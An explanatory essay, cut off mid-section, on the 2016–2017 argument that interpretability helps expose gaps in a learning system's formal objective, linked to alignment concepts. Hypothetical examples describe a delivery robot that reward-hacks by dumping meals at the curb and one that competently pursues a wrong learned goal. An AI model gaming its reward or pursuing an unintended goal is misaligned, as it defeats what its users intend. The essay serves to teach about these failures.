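# The incompleteness argument for interpretability (2016–2017) and its resemblance to AI misalignment

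## Formal objectives, trained models and the interpretability debate of 2016 and 2017

Machine learning is the practice of building a program by fitting it to data instead of writing its rules by hand. These programs often work well, but people frequently cannot tell how they arrive at their outputs. Interpretability research tries to make them understandable. In 2016 and 2017, several researchers wrote position papers arguing that this is needed because the objective a designer gives a learning system leaves out part of what people want from it, and someone who understands how the system works might notice the omission.

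The incompleteness argument resembles a concern in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Alignment researchers worry about the gap between what people want and what they manage to write down. They also worry that training can produce a system that pursues a different objective even when the designer has written down exactly the right one. The researchers who wrote on interpretability in 2016 and 2017 did not discuss that possibility. Some came close by describing models that learn bad rules from quirks in the data, but they criticized only the objectives that people had written. This raises the questions of why they went no further and whether their argument also covers cases where the written objective is right but the trained system pursues another.

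Five papers matter most, four of them about interpretability or recommending it, and one from AI safety for comparison:

- January 2016: Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, applied the vocabulary of safety engineering to learned models. He worked at IBM.
- June 2016: Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, asked what people mean when they call a model interpretable. He wrote the paper for a workshop on the subject.
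- June 2016: Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, set out five research problems about accidents. This is the AI safety paper on the list, and it mentions transparency only among related topics.
- October 2016: Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, extended Varshney's paper, with longer treatments of surgical robots, self-driving cars and loan decisions.
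- February 2017: Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed a definition of interpretability and ways to test for it.

The dates are those of first publication, but two of the texts changed afterwards. The current version of Lipton's paper cites a web page he consulted on February 22, 2017, and the current version of Varshney and Alemzadeh's paper cites a conference paper from June 2017, so some of the wording in either may be later than its listed date. The writers also knew some of one another's work. Varshney thanked Been Kim for asking what he meant by "robustness." A year later, Doshi-Velez and Kim thanked Varshney for his feedback and cited both his paper with Alemzadeh and the one by Amodei and colleagues.

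### How a system learns from a score

Supervised learning starts from examples paired with the right answers. Suppose a restaurant wants to predict how long its deliveries will take. It has records of past orders (the distance, hour, weather and number of dishes) and of how many minutes each delivery took. The facts about an order are called its features, and the delivery time is its label. A model is a function that takes the features and predicts the label. The designer chooses a loss function, which compares each prediction with the right answer and returns a number that is larger when the prediction is worse. Training then adjusts the model to reduce the average of these numbers.

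Statisticians call that average the empirical risk. Varshney began his analysis of machine learning from it. Written out term by term, it is:

$$\hat{R}(h) = \frac{L(h(x_1), y_1) + L(h(x_2), y_2) + \cdots + L(h(x_m), y_m)}{m}$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $m$ is the number of training examples.
- $x_1$ stands for the features of the first example and $y_1$ for its label, and so on up to $x_m$ and $y_m$ for the last.
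- $h$ is the model, so $h(x_1)$ is its guess for the first example.
- $L$ is the loss function. For numerical predictions a common choice is the squared error, which for the first example is $(h(x_1) - y_1)^2$.
- $\hat{R}(h)$ is the empirical risk of $h$, its average loss over the $m$ examples.

Suppose three past deliveries lasted 20, 30 and 40 minutes, and a model guesses 21, 28 and 42. The squared errors are 1, 4 and 4, and the empirical risk is their average, 3. If a small adjustment moves the second guess from 28 to 29 and leaves the others alone, the risk falls to 2, so training favors that kind of adjustment. In a neural network, the adjustable parts are the weights, numbers that set the strength of the connections between simple processing units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that training changes the weights in response to the model's mistakes, and that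 the features the network comes to rely on emerge from this process rather than being coded by hand.

The restaurant wants a low average loss over all the orders it will ever receive, not just those three deliveries. This average is the true risk, $R(h) = \mathbb{E}[L(h(X), Y)]$, where $X$ and $Y$ are the features and label of an order picked at random from the whole population and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the expected value. Nobody can compute it directly, because nobody knows the probabilities involved. According to statistical theory, however, the empirical risk approaches the true risk as the number of examples grows. With few examples and a very flexible family of models, the empirical risk can be far from the true risk, so designers restrict how complicated the model may become. Varshney stressed that the examples must also come from the same distribution as the cases the model will be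 used on. Sometimes they do not, a mismatch usually called distribution shift.

The loss function takes only the guess and the label as inputs, so any concern that the designer has not turned into a difference between those two numbers has no effect on training. Squared error, for instance, treats a delivery that arrives five minutes before the estimate the same as one that arrives five minutes after it, although customers do not. The empirical risk, in turn, depends on the model only through its guesses on the $m$ training examples. Two models that agree on all of those examples therefore have the same empirical risk, however differently they behave on other orders. If training settles on one of them, something other than the empirical risk must explain why, such as the form of the model or the details of the training procedure.

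Reinforcement learning trains a system without giving it the right answers. The system, usually called an agent, takes an action, the situation changes, and a reward function returns a number for how good the result was. Over many attempts, the training procedure makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. The goal is normally to maximize the total reward over time, often with later rewards counting for somewhat less. Because each action affects the next situation, the agent's behavior partly determines what it learns from, whereas a model trained on delivery records learns from a fixed set.

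Lipton confined his analysis mainly to supervised learning, but he remarked that reinforcement learning also depends on a well-defined scalar objective, meaning a single number to maximize or minimize. The same holds for today's large language models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers first train them on enormous collections of text and other material, and later use reinforcement learning to reward desirable outputs and penalize undesirable ones. The reward may reflect human preferences or come from tasks where correctness matters, such as mathematics and code.

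### Intended goal, formal objective, acquired objective

The *intended goal* is what the designers, users or affected people want from a system, whether or not anyone has written it down. Amodei and colleagues referred to such a goal when they described an accident as a case where a designer had a task in mind, "perhaps informally specified," and the system built for it did something harmful and unexpected. People may want different things from the same system. In Varshney's example of a loan decision, the applicant wants approval, the lender wants to approve people who will repay, and society wants fair treatment of protected groups.

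The *formal objective* is the loss, reward or score that the designer writes down and training optimizes. The *acquired objective* is a goal that the system pursues as a result of training, and it may differ from the formal objective.

To see how a fault can arise in either place, suppose the restaurant buys a delivery robot and trains it by reinforcement learning. The owner wants each meal to reach the person who ordered it, but at first she gives the robot one point for every meal that leaves its box. The robot learns to open the box at the curb and tip the meals out. This difference between the intended goal and the formal objective is a *specification gap*. The robot's behavior is an example of *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the formal objective in a way that defeats the intended goal.

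So she corrects the reward. The robot now earns a point only when a meal is in the hands of the person who ordered it, which we will assume is exactly what she wants. She trains the robot in the evening, when customers waiting for food have their porch lights on and their neighbors don't. Under those conditions, a robot can collect every point by going either to the address on the order or to the lit porch. Hers learns to go to the lit porch. Some weeks later, a customer forgets to turn on the light while the family next door leaves theirs on. The robot crosses the street safely, climbs the neighbors' steps and gives them the customer's dinner.

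The corrected reward gave the right score on every training run, and it would have given this delivery zero had anyone computed it. The fault is therefore a mismatch between the formal objective and what the robot does. It differs from ordinary incompetence, such as falling over on the steps, because the robot headed for the wrong house. Researchers now use the term *goal misgeneralization* for the competent pursuit of a wrong goal in new situations after training with correct feedback.

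One way to resist this description is to deny that the robot has a goal at all. Perhaps it has only a *learned rule* that maps camera input to wheel movements, and talk of an objective adds nothing. That is clearly the better description of the program that predicts delivery times, which outputs a number and stops. The word "objective" becomes more useful the more a system can reach the same end by different routes, for instance by going around a parked van to get to the lit porch. In 2019, Hubinger and co-authors coined the term *mesa-objective* for the narrower case in which the trained model is itself an optimizer, so saying that a system has a mesa-objective is a stronger claim than saying it has an objective.

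The other way is to say that the owner should have trained the robot at noon as well, so her description of the problem was incomplete. Whether this is right depends largely on whether the choice of training situations counts as part of the formal objective. If it does, the porch light looks like one more thing that a designer forgot to write down; otherwise, she wrote down everything correctly and still got the wrong robot.

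Recent safety documents routinely draw this distinction. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) traces goal misspecification to the difficulty of defining precisely what people find unacceptable, and treats goal misgeneralization as a separate way to lose control of a system, possible "even if we specify our goals perfectly." Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise gives a flawed specification and an unintended learned goal as two possible sources of misalignment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts defining a system's purpose and checking that the system works as specified under separate headings. That division is older than the one at issue here, and broader, because it also covers systems that depart from their specification through a programming error rather than a learned objective.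 It would be unfair to expect people writing in 2016 to use the vocabulary of these later documents, but the distinction itself requires only the formula above and a set of training examples consistent with two different behaviors.

### What interpretability meant

Doshi-Velez and Kim defined interpretability as the ability "to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human." They based this on a dictionary definition and conceded that a formal definition of explanation remained elusive. They counted more than 20,000 publications on Google Scholar related to interpretability in machine learning from the previous five years, but found little consensus on what interpretability meant or how to measure it. Some researchers reasoned that if a system was useful in an application, it must be interpretable somehow. Others declared a class of models interpretable, such as short lists of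 if-then rules, and then looked for the best model within that class. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought both approaches relied on researchers knowing interpretability when they saw it.

Lipton had reached much the same conclusion the year before, in sharper terms. He argued that the word "interpretability" had no agreed meaning and that claims about it could take on a "quasi-scientific character." *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) later attributed both papers to a lack of consensus and rigor about the field's definition, aims and practices. These writers were therefore asking why people want interpretability partly to work out what it was.

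The most useful distinction from the period is Lipton's, between transparency and post-hoc explanation. Transparency concerns how a model works, and Lipton described three versions of it. The strictest requires that a person could work through the whole calculation from the inputs and parameters in a reasonable time. This depends on the model's size as much as on its type, so a compact neural network may do better than a huge decision tree. A weaker version requires each part of the model to have an intuitive meaning, as when one branch of a decision tree covers all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. Such meanings can be fragile. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. The third version concerns the training algorithm. Training can be proven to reach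 a unique solution for linear models, but there was no comparable guarantee for deep neural networks.

A *post-hoc explanation* accounts for a model's output after the fact and need not describe the computation that produced it. It may be a sentence in plain English, a set of similar past cases ("this tumor resembles these others"), or a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image where a change would most affect the output. Such explanations work on models nobody understands, with no loss of accuracy. However, they may hold only for a narrow range of inputs. Lipton warned that moving a single pixel may yield a very different saliency map. He did not consider the distinction between transparency and post-hoc explanation absolute.

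Doshi-Velez and Kim also distinguished global from local explanations. A global explanation describes the general patterns in a model, while a local one gives the reasons for a single decision, such as the rejection of a loan application. They suggested that people looking for bias may need a global explanation, and people who want a particular decision justified may need a local one. A local explanation of one successful evening delivery by the delivery robot could mention the correct house, the clear path and the lit porch, and still leave the owner unaware that the robot would go to any house on the street with its porch light on.

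## The argument from an incomplete or mismatched formal objective

In *A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability*, a differently titled version of their paper, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) said that some systems need no explanation. Computers choose advertisements for web pages, sort mail by postal code and help aircraft avoid collisions without anyone reviewing each output. They thought this was acceptable when a bad output has no significant consequences, as when a reader sees an advertisement for shoes she doesn't want. They also thought it was acceptable when people have studied a problem so thoroughly, and tested systems on it in real use for so long, that they trust a system's decisions even though it is imperfect.

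People do need explanations, on their account, when the formalization of the problem is incomplete. They made the case in a few sentences and left several steps implicit. Spelled out, it runs roughly like this:

1. People want something from the system that the formal statement of the problem leaves out.
2. Training cannot improve what the formal statement leaves out, and tests based on that statement cannot measure it.
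3. A person who sees the reasons for the system's outputs can compare them with everything she wants, including the parts nobody wrote down.
4. So where mistakes matter, and a good record has not already earned the system people's trust, people need explanations.

Doshi-Velez and Kim called incompleteness a "fundamental barrier to optimization and evaluation." Training adjusts the model according to the loss, so a concern that never changes the loss has no effect on those adjustments. The barrier to evaluation is worse, because evaluation is how designers would normally discover the problem. They test the finished model on examples held back from training, usually with the same loss or a similar measure such as the share of correct answers. If the loss omits a concern, so does the test, and a model that fails badly on that concern can still get an excellent score.

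Later that year Kim and Doshi-Velez presented the argument at a machine learning conference. One of their slides reads "More data or more clever algorithm won't help" (Kim and Doshi-Velez 2017, *Interpretable Machine Learning*). The slides replace "incompleteness" with "fundamental underspecification in the problem," meaning that the people who set up the problem left something out. This can confuse readers today because "underspecification" now usually means that many different models fit the training objective equally well but behave differently in use.

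### Incompleteness and uncertainty

Designers often know that a system will make mistakes and can say how large they are likely to be. Doshi-Velez and Kim gave the example of a computer that estimates a missile's position by combining several sources. The computer can also calculate how far off its estimate is likely to be, and people who rely on the estimate can account for that margin. Doshi-Velez and Kim put learning from a small data set or with limited sensors in the same class. The resulting errors have a measurable spread, which more data or better sensors would reduce.

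Incompleteness instead produces what they called "unquantified bias." Their example was the effect of using domain knowledge to choose a model. If a cardiologist prefers one model because it agrees with what she knows about hearts, her preference biases the results by an amount that isn't included in any margin of error.

A designer who has thought of something important that her objective might omit can, it seems, treat that incompleteness as uncertainty. She can assign a probability to the omission and make the system more cautious accordingly. She could also assign a probability to omissions she hasn't thought of, but neither she nor the training procedure could use that number to work out which outputs to change. Explanations are supposed to help here by giving her something concrete to react to.

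Doshi-Velez and Kim took the link between explanation and incompleteness from psychology, quoting a remark by Frank Keil and co-authors that "explanations may highlight an incompleteness." Keil and his co-authors were writing about the limits of people's understanding, but Doshi-Velez and Kim applied the remark to the formal problem that a designer sets for a machine. They claimed only that explanations are one way to make the effects of gaps in that problem visible. Someone still has to recognize a gap and close it.

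### Five kinds of incompleteness

Doshi-Velez and Kim illustrated incompleteness with five cases, which have less in common than the shared name suggests.

Of the cases Doshi-Velez and Kim describe, "mismatched objectives" is the closest to AI alignment. In this case, a system optimizes a proxy, meaning a measurable stand-in for the ultimate goal, that leaves out part of that goal. They give two examples of this specification gap. A clinical system optimizes cholesterol control without considering how likely patients are to follow the treatment, and an automotive engineer has a model that predicts engine failures but wants to learn how to build a better car.

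Their heading "safety" covers testing rather than the alignment problem. Nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail, and running it on every possible input is usually infeasible. Suppose a self-driving car's behavior depended on only 30 yes-or-no conditions, such as whether it is raining and whether a cyclist is ahead. Testing all $2^{30}$ combinations, more than a billion, would take over 2,000 years at one test a minute. They added that testers might not recognize every bad output when they saw it. A car with a flawless reward function could still do something terrible in a situation that nobody tested, so the delivery robot that follows porch lights is a better example of incomplete testing than of a mismatched objective.

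Under "ethics", Doshi-Velez and Kim described two difficulties. A lender may want to approve loans fairly but find fairness too abstract to encode. Or she may encode protections for particular groups and then discover a bias she had not considered. Their example of the second was word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words and that a program learns from large amounts of text. Researchers noticed only afterwards that embeddings had picked up a gender bias from the text. Doshi-Velez and Kim counted this as incompleteness in the problem, although one could equally describe it as something undesirable that the program learned.

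When the goal is scientific understanding, the explanation is a source of knowledge rather than a check on the product. A biologist who trains a model on genetic data wants knowledge, but no loss function can reward it because nobody can state completely what knowledge is. According to Doshi-Velez and Kim, the best she can do is ask for explanations that she can turn into knowledge.

Finally, a designer may have several objectives, each of them perfectly well defined, that compete. Their examples were privacy against the quality of predictions, and privacy against the prevention of discrimination. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two models. One scores 90 for accuracy and 10 for privacy loss, the other 84 and 4. To combine the two measures the hospital needs a weight $\lambda$ that says how much accuracy a point of privacy is worth:

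$$\text{score} = \text{accuracy} - \lambda \times \text{privacy loss}$$

The more accurate model is better if $\lambda$ is below 1, and the more private one is better if $\lambda$ is above 1. Even with exact measurements, the hospital can't decide between them until somebody chooses $\lambda$, perhaps differently for different patients. Kim and Doshi-Velez's slides use the example of choosing among antidepressants, where several may work and the patient has to decide which side effects to risk.

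A designer could quickly add a missing cholesterol term, but she could never list every situation a car might meet, and she would not know how to begin writing a formula for knowledge. The slides stretch the idea further by adding debugging and the case where the law requires an explanation, and they include an invitation for the audience to contribute examples. The legal case fits poorly, because if a statute gives loan applicants a right to an explanation, the lender owes them one whether or not it left anything out of its objective. With these additions, "incompleteness" covers almost every reason someone might want an explanation.

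### Two cholesterol drugs

Doshi-Velez and Kim mentioned the cholesterol example in one clause and gave no figures. Invented numbers make it easier to see how an explanation is meant to work. Suppose a system recommends one of two drugs, and its formal objective is to maximize the fall in cholesterol among patients who take the drug as prescribed. Suppose also that patients who stop taking a drug get no benefit.

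| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in cholesterol among patients who take it | 50% | 35% |
| Share of patients who keep taking it | 40% | 80% |
| Average fall among all patients prescribed it | 20% | 28% |

The system maximizes $r$, the fall in cholesterol among patients who take the drug, while the clinic wants to maximize $r \times a$, where $a$ is the share who keep taking it. For drug A the product is $0.50 \times 0.40 = 0.20$, and for drug B it is $0.35 \times 0.80 = 0.28$. The system recommends A, although the clinic's patients would on average do better on B. Drug A would be better for them only if more than 56% of patients kept taking it, since $0.28 / 0.50 = 0.56$.

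More data would not correct the recommendation. Suppose the trials behind the two percentages were small, so each percentage could be off by ten points. Larger trials would reduce that error and make it more certain that A lowers cholesterol more than B among people who take it, so the system would recommend the wrong drug with greater confidence. Testing the system on new patients from the same kind of trial would not reveal the problem either.

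Now suppose the system also explains that it recommends drug A because drug A lowers cholesterol by 50% and drug B by only 35%. A doctor who has watched patients abandon drug A will notice that this reason leaves out whether patients will take the drug. She can overrule the recommendation, and she can ask the designer to replace $r$ with $r \times a$, after which the system will recommend B. The explanation shows her what the recommendation depends on, and she supplies the missing term from her own experience. A doctor who knew nothing about adherence would read the same explanation and approve drug A.

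The doctor also needs to know that the explanation lists everything that affected the recommendation. Otherwise, she can't conclude that the system ignores adherence just because the explanation doesn't mention it. Many explanations include only the two or three most important factors, and adherence could be one of those left out. A short rule that she can read in full would assure her that nothing was omitted, but a summary written afterwards would not.

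Leaving out adherence can look like a fault in the objective or a fault in the data, depending on which the designer decides to repair. The designer could have kept the loss function and changed the data. If the records had given the fall in cholesterol for everyone who received a prescription, including those who soon stopped taking the pills, they would already have reflected adherence, and minimizing an ordinary prediction error would have led to drug B.

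### Where the incompleteness may lie

Later in the paper, Doshi-Velez and Kim considered what makes different tasks require similar explanations. They suggested that the right kind of explanation may depend on which part of the problem is incomplete. The incompleteness could involve inputs, constraints, domains, internal model structure, costs, or even the need to understand the training algorithm. They offered this as a hypothesis for others to test.

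They did not define the items, though most have a natural reading. A drug recommender that never receives information about adherence has incomplete inputs, and one whose score ignores adherence has incomplete costs. A delivery robot that trained only in the evening has an incomplete domain. "Internal model structure" is harder to interpret. It may mean that people do not know what is going on inside the model, or that the designer specified the outputs but not how the model should arrive at them. On the second reading, the robot that looks for porch lights and the robot that reads house numbers both satisfied everything their owner specified, and the difference between them is a case of incomplete internal model structure.

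This is the closest Doshi-Velez and Kim came to the idea that a system might acquire an objective of its own, and they did not develop it. They then used self-driving cars to illustrate how severe an incompleteness can be. Someone may be merely curious about how the cars make decisions, may want to check a general property such as safe urban driving, or may have a specific list of situations to check, such as the sensor readings that would make a car leave the road by 10 centimeters. At the end of the paper, they recommended that researchers describe their work by answering a set of questions, beginning with "How is the problem formulation incomplete?" Their two sample answers, about a safe healthcare agent and about simple linear models, both attribute the incompleteness to unknown inputs and don't mention what goes on inside the model.

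### Lipton's argument from mismatch

Lipton had published a similar argument the year before, but he inferred a gap in the formal problem from the fact that people ask for explanations, whereas Doshi-Velez and Kim started with the gap and concluded that people need explanations. He made the inference most explicit in a later version of his article, published in *Communications of the ACM*. There he noted that the usual measures of a supervised model require only its predictions and the right answers. If people who have seen the score still want an interpretation, they must care about something that the score leaves out.

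The inference isn't conclusive. Lipton observed that someone might feel more at ease with a model she understands, even if the understanding serves no obvious purpose. He also pointed out that if trusting a model meant only being confident in its accuracy, a sufficiently accurate model would deserve trust and interpretability would be pointless. A demand for explanations is therefore evidence of a missing objective, but finding out what the objective is requires asking the people who make the demand.

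Lipton's main example was an employer who wants a hiring program that selects productive people and also acts ethically and legally. She can measure productivity, at least roughly, and train a model to predict it. In the workshop version of the paper, Lipton asserted that ethics and legality "don't admit direct optimization." In the magazine version, he instead asked how anyone would write a function that measures them. He added that if the employer could write one, she might just include it in the objective function and consider the problem solved.

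The magazine version also gives a reason to think that legality is a special kind of omission. Whether an act is legal often depends on why someone did it. Lipton mentioned the difference between murder and manslaughter, and pointed out that whether an employer based a decision on race, directly or indirectly, affects its legality. Suppose two hiring models make identical recommendations for every applicant in the test set, but one relies on work samples and the other on neighborhood, which in this city happens to track race. Any score calculated from the recommendations and outcomes will be the same for both models, even though they reach their recommendations differently. In the cholesterol example, the designer could repair the score by adding a term for adherence, but no term based only on these recommendations and outcomes would distinguish the hiring models. To tell them apart, someone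 has to examine the models themselves or test them on other applicants.

Lipton also counted distribution shift as a mismatch. For example, after an online store trains a program to recommend products, new products arrive and customers' tastes change. Sometimes using a model changes the setting. Lipton warned that if a police department sends more officers wherever a model predicts crime, the model may help perpetuate a cycle of over-policing and incarceration. He gave another such case, a pneumonia model that rated asthmatic patients as low-risk because doctors had treated them more aggressively.

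People can also change their behavior to suit a model, and understanding the model makes this easier. Lipton reported that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, chose a simple statistical model partly because it was interpretable. But a customer who knows that a low debt ratio helps can improve hers without becoming more likely to repay a loan. If she owes \$2,000 against a \$4,000 limit, she can halve the ratio by asking for an \$8,000 limit and spending no more than before. Kim and Doshi-Velez listed the prevention of gaming among the reasons not to want interpretability, and connected it with mismatched objectives. The connection makes sense because an explanation that helps the designer find a flaw in a proxy also helps other people exploit it.

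Lipton treated the missing ethics and the changing store as two examples of a formal problem that matches the real task imperfectly, but they call for different repairs. The store may already have the right objective, to recommend products that customers will like, and need only newer data. Lipton's account therefore already covers some systems that go wrong under a correct objective. He did not consider that such a system might go wrong by competently pursuing some other goal. In his examples, a model's predictions stop being accurate or useful.

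### Richer objectives and their limits

Lipton said he concentrated on supervised learning because his interest had begun with the common claim that linear models are easier to interpret than deep neural networks, and because a broader scope would not serve his aims. In the magazine he added that supervised learning dominates practical applications.

For some mismatches his remedy was a better objective. He recommended richer loss functions and performance metrics, and named two existing kinds. In cost-sensitive learning, the designer charges more for some mistakes than for others. A restaurant might count each minute by which a delivery is later than predicted as three times as bad as a minute by which it is earlier. Sparsity-inducing regularizers add a penalty that discourages a model from using many features. A common one for linear models adds up the sizes of the weights:

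$$\hat{R}(h) + \lambda \left( |w_1| + |w_2| + \cdots + |w_n| \right)$$

Here $\hat{R}(h)$ is again the empirical risk, $w_1$ to $w_n$ are the weights on the $n$ features, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. As $\lambda$ increases, more weights become exactly zero, so the model depends on fewer features. The penalty rewards a kind of simplicity, so the designer has included part of what people mean by interpretability in the formal objective.

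Lipton also considered whether reinforcement learning would do better. An agent that acts in the world can learn what its actions cause, which a model trained on fixed records cannot easily do, although the agent's experiments may have bad consequences. In a revision of the workshop paper, Lipton added that reinforcement learning also needs a scalar objective, so switching to it is unlikely to help with a problem like fairness, where people struggle to say exactly what success would be. This extends his argument to agents, but covers only the objectives that people write for them. He did not ask whether an agent given the right scalar objective would learn to pursue it.

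On both accounts, interpretability compensates for a failure to formalize. Doshi-Velez and Kim observed that researchers working on fairness and privacy had formalized some of their criteria and made rapid progress without needing interpretability. In their slides, they wrote more bluntly of goals such as privacy and trust that "once formalized, you may not need interpretability." This conclusion assumes, though none of them said so, that a system trained on a complete objective will do what the objective rewards. The owner of the delivery robot still had good reason to look inside it after she had corrected its reward to match what she wanted.

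### Explanations that mislead

Lipton was the more suspicious of explanations. He cautioned against accepting post-hoc explanations blindly, "especially when optimized to placate subjective demands." Designers who choose the explanations that people find satisfying may, even unintentionally, end up with a system that produces plausible but misleading ones. He compared this with college admissions and hiring, where, according to the journalists and social scientists he cited, talk of "leadership" or "originality" often disguises racial or gender discrimination.

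One system Lipton described shows how explanations could mislead without anyone intending it. Samantha Krening and co-authors trained one model to choose actions in a game and another to explain the first model's strategy in words. The second model learned by imitating human players' explanations. Lipton remarked that its explanations may not faithfully describe the first model's decisions, however plausible they sound.

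The same design would be dangerous in the cholesterol example. Suppose the clinic trained an explanation program on notes in which doctors justified their prescriptions. Doctors think about adherence, so their notes often mention it. When the system recommended drug A for its 50% fall in cholesterol, the program might write that A was a good choice because this patient was likely to keep taking it. A doctor reading this would think her concern about adherence had been addressed. The explanation would hide the gap in the objective, most effectively for the considerations that doctors mention most often.

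The incompleteness argument works only for explanations that report what the system's output depended on. Doshi-Velez and Kim did not make this a condition, though the tests with real users that they proposed would catch some explanations that fail it. Lipton complained in the magazine that researchers had dodged the question of what makes an explanation correct, and that some just asked people which explanation they preferred.

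Doshi-Velez and Kim differed from Lipton in their attitudes to explanations, but all three traced the problem to how people set up the task. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's cases, somebody has failed to state a goal, list a situation, anticipate a bias or settle a trade-off, while in Lipton's, somebody has chosen too simple an objective or unrepresentative data. Lipton wrote that practitioners and researchers share the responsibility for ensuring machine learning's "alignment with societal desiderata," by which he meant solving the right problems.

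### How later writers used the argument

Some writers changed the argument's meaning when they repeated it. Karim, Mishra and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Learning Interpretability*, cited Doshi-Velez and Kim and gave the example of a lender who wants few defaults and no discrimination but optimizes only the default rate. They then listed incomplete formalization as a cause of models being hard to interpret. Doshi-Velez and Kim had said that an incomplete objective is a reason to want an interpretable model, not that it makes a model opaque. A program that follows the rule "recommend the drug with the larger fall in cholesterol" is easy to understand, even though its objective is badly incomplete.

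Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, took Lipton's suspicion of post-hoc explanations much further. She argued that trying to explain opaque models was likely to perpetuate bad practices and could cause catastrophic harm, and that designers should instead build models that people can understand. This would clearly help the doctor choosing between two drugs, because she could see for herself that the model ignores adherence.

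*Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability* (Kim and Doshi-Velez, 2021) presented interpretability as one of several ways to check whether a system behaves as promised, alongside publishing the data and code, measuring performance before and after release, and designing systems with guaranteed properties. Kim and Doshi-Velez insisted that the public and its representatives, not technologists, should define what counts as safe or fair, and wrote that AI systems "are forcing us to quantify our values." In 2017 they had emphasized how much people could not formalize, but by 2021 they regarded formalizing it as a political task that society could not avoid. They also named personalized news and advertising as an area where the public had yet to agree on what to allow, although in 2017 they had listed advertising software among the systems that needed no explanation.

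They kept the core of the incompleteness argument, though, and gave a clearer reason for it. Anyone who measures a system's performance has to decide in advance what to measure. A bank that tracks its loan decisions by race, gender and age will not learn that it is failing a group it never thought to record. According to Kim and Doshi-Velez, post-hoc methods are meant to expose all the factors that matter to a system's output, so they can reveal flaws people were not looking for. In their example, an image classifier is supposed to detect cash machines, and a user wonders why the explanation highlights the person standing in front of one. If the user's suspicion is right, the classifier learned to look for people. That flaw does not come from a gap in the objective, since the label "cash machine" is correct.

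The same article supports Lipton's warning with an experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, who compared saliency maps for trained networks and for networks that made random predictions. Kim and Doshi-Velez reported that many methods produced similar maps for both. Researchers had overlooked this partly because the maps showed what they expected to see. Yet some of these methods helped people complete tasks better or faster, so Kim and Doshi-Velez thought only studies with human subjects could show which kinds of explanation help people find faults.

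By then other researchers had begun to apply the mismatch argument to interpretability research itself. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, objected that researchers optimized their methods for narrow technical objectives but claimed broad and often underspecified uses for them. For example, a method whose formal objective is to approximate a model closely near one input may meet that objective perfectly and still be of no use to a doctor deciding whether to trust a recommendation.

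Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, made this criticism precise for feature attribution, which assigns each input feature a number for its importance. They showed that popular methods give importance to features that have no statistical association with what the model predicts. In their simplest example, a model has to recover a quantity $Y$ from two measurements. The measurement $X_2$ is unrelated to $Y$, and the measurement $X_1$ equals $Y - X_2$. The best linear model adds the two together:

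$$X_1 + X_2 = (Y - X_2) + X_2 = Y$$

If $Y$ is 5 and $X_2$ is 2, then $X_1$ is 3, and the model adds the two measurements and correctly outputs 5. Both have a weight of 1, so a method that judges importance by the weights rates them equally. But $X_2$ alone reveals nothing about $Y$, and the model uses it only to remove a disturbance from $X_1$. Haufe and colleagues gave a medical example in which a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure changes with age, a good model may use age to adjust the blood pressure reading.

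This is a problem for the doctor in the incompleteness argument, who is supposed to compare the system's reasons with what she knows. If she is told that age was important, she might conclude that the model wrongly treats age as a sign of the disease, and reject a sound model. The same problem affects Lipton's hiring example. Haufe and colleagues pointed out that a hiring model may put weight on a protected attribute because it discriminates, or because it is removing that attribute's influence from another feature, and the weight alone doesn't show which. Rudin's advice doesn't avoid the problem either, because the model that adds two numbers is about as simple as a model can be, and interpreting it still requires knowing how the data came about.

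Haufe and colleagues proposed formalizing explanation itself. Researchers would find out what the people concerned need to know, state it as a formal problem, and then design a method that provably solves it. This would finally let researchers say when an explanation is wrong. But a formal statement of what people need from an explanation can leave something out, just as a formal statement of what they need from a drug recommender can. Haufe and colleagues acknowledged that a formalization's correctness cannot readily be validated by formal means. They recommended that teams from several disciplines and professions seek consensus on whether it matches what people intended.

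*The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026), by Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, makes interpretability part of the training problem. They credited Doshi-Velez and Kim and Lipton, among others, with foundational work, but complained that earlier theories had not led systematically to methods. They took from Rudin the idea of adding a condition to ordinary training, so that the designer looks for the model with the smallest error among those a particular user can interpret. For users with a fixed vocabulary and limited time, they proposed three requirements. The model must use each concept as the user does, its output must depend only on those concepts, and it must combine them in ways the user can follow. A designer can penalize violations during training, which only encourages interpretability, or build the requirements into the model's architecture, which guarantees them. They reported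 that language models built this way performed as well as comparable opaque ones.

Doshi-Velez and Kim saw interpretability as a way to notice what the formal objective had left out. Barbiero and colleagues made it another requirement for the designer to specify. A drug recommender with cholesterol as its only concept could satisfy all three of their requirements and still choose drug A. The doctor could at least be certain that only cholesterol had affected the choice, and therefore that the system had ignored adherence.

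## Wrong rules learned from data, and interpretability as a safety measure

A designer can write down the right objective and still get a bad model, because training data contain patterns that don't last and patterns that people misread. Among the researchers who recommended interpretability in 2016 and 2017, Varshney and Alemzadeh paid the most attention to this problem. They wanted people to read what a model had learned and remove the dangerous parts, so they came closer than Lipton or Doshi-Velez and Kim to looking for a fault inside the trained model.

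### Risk and epistemic uncertainty

Varshney and Alemzadeh borrowed their definition of safety from Möller and Hansson, who had compared safety practices across many branches of engineering. On this definition, making a system safe means reducing the risk and epistemic uncertainty of harmful outcomes. An unwanted outcome counts as harmful only if its effect on people is severe enough. Varshney and Alemzadeh did not consider a badly chosen advertisement severe enough, even though someone who sees only advertisements for low-paid jobs might eventually be worse off.

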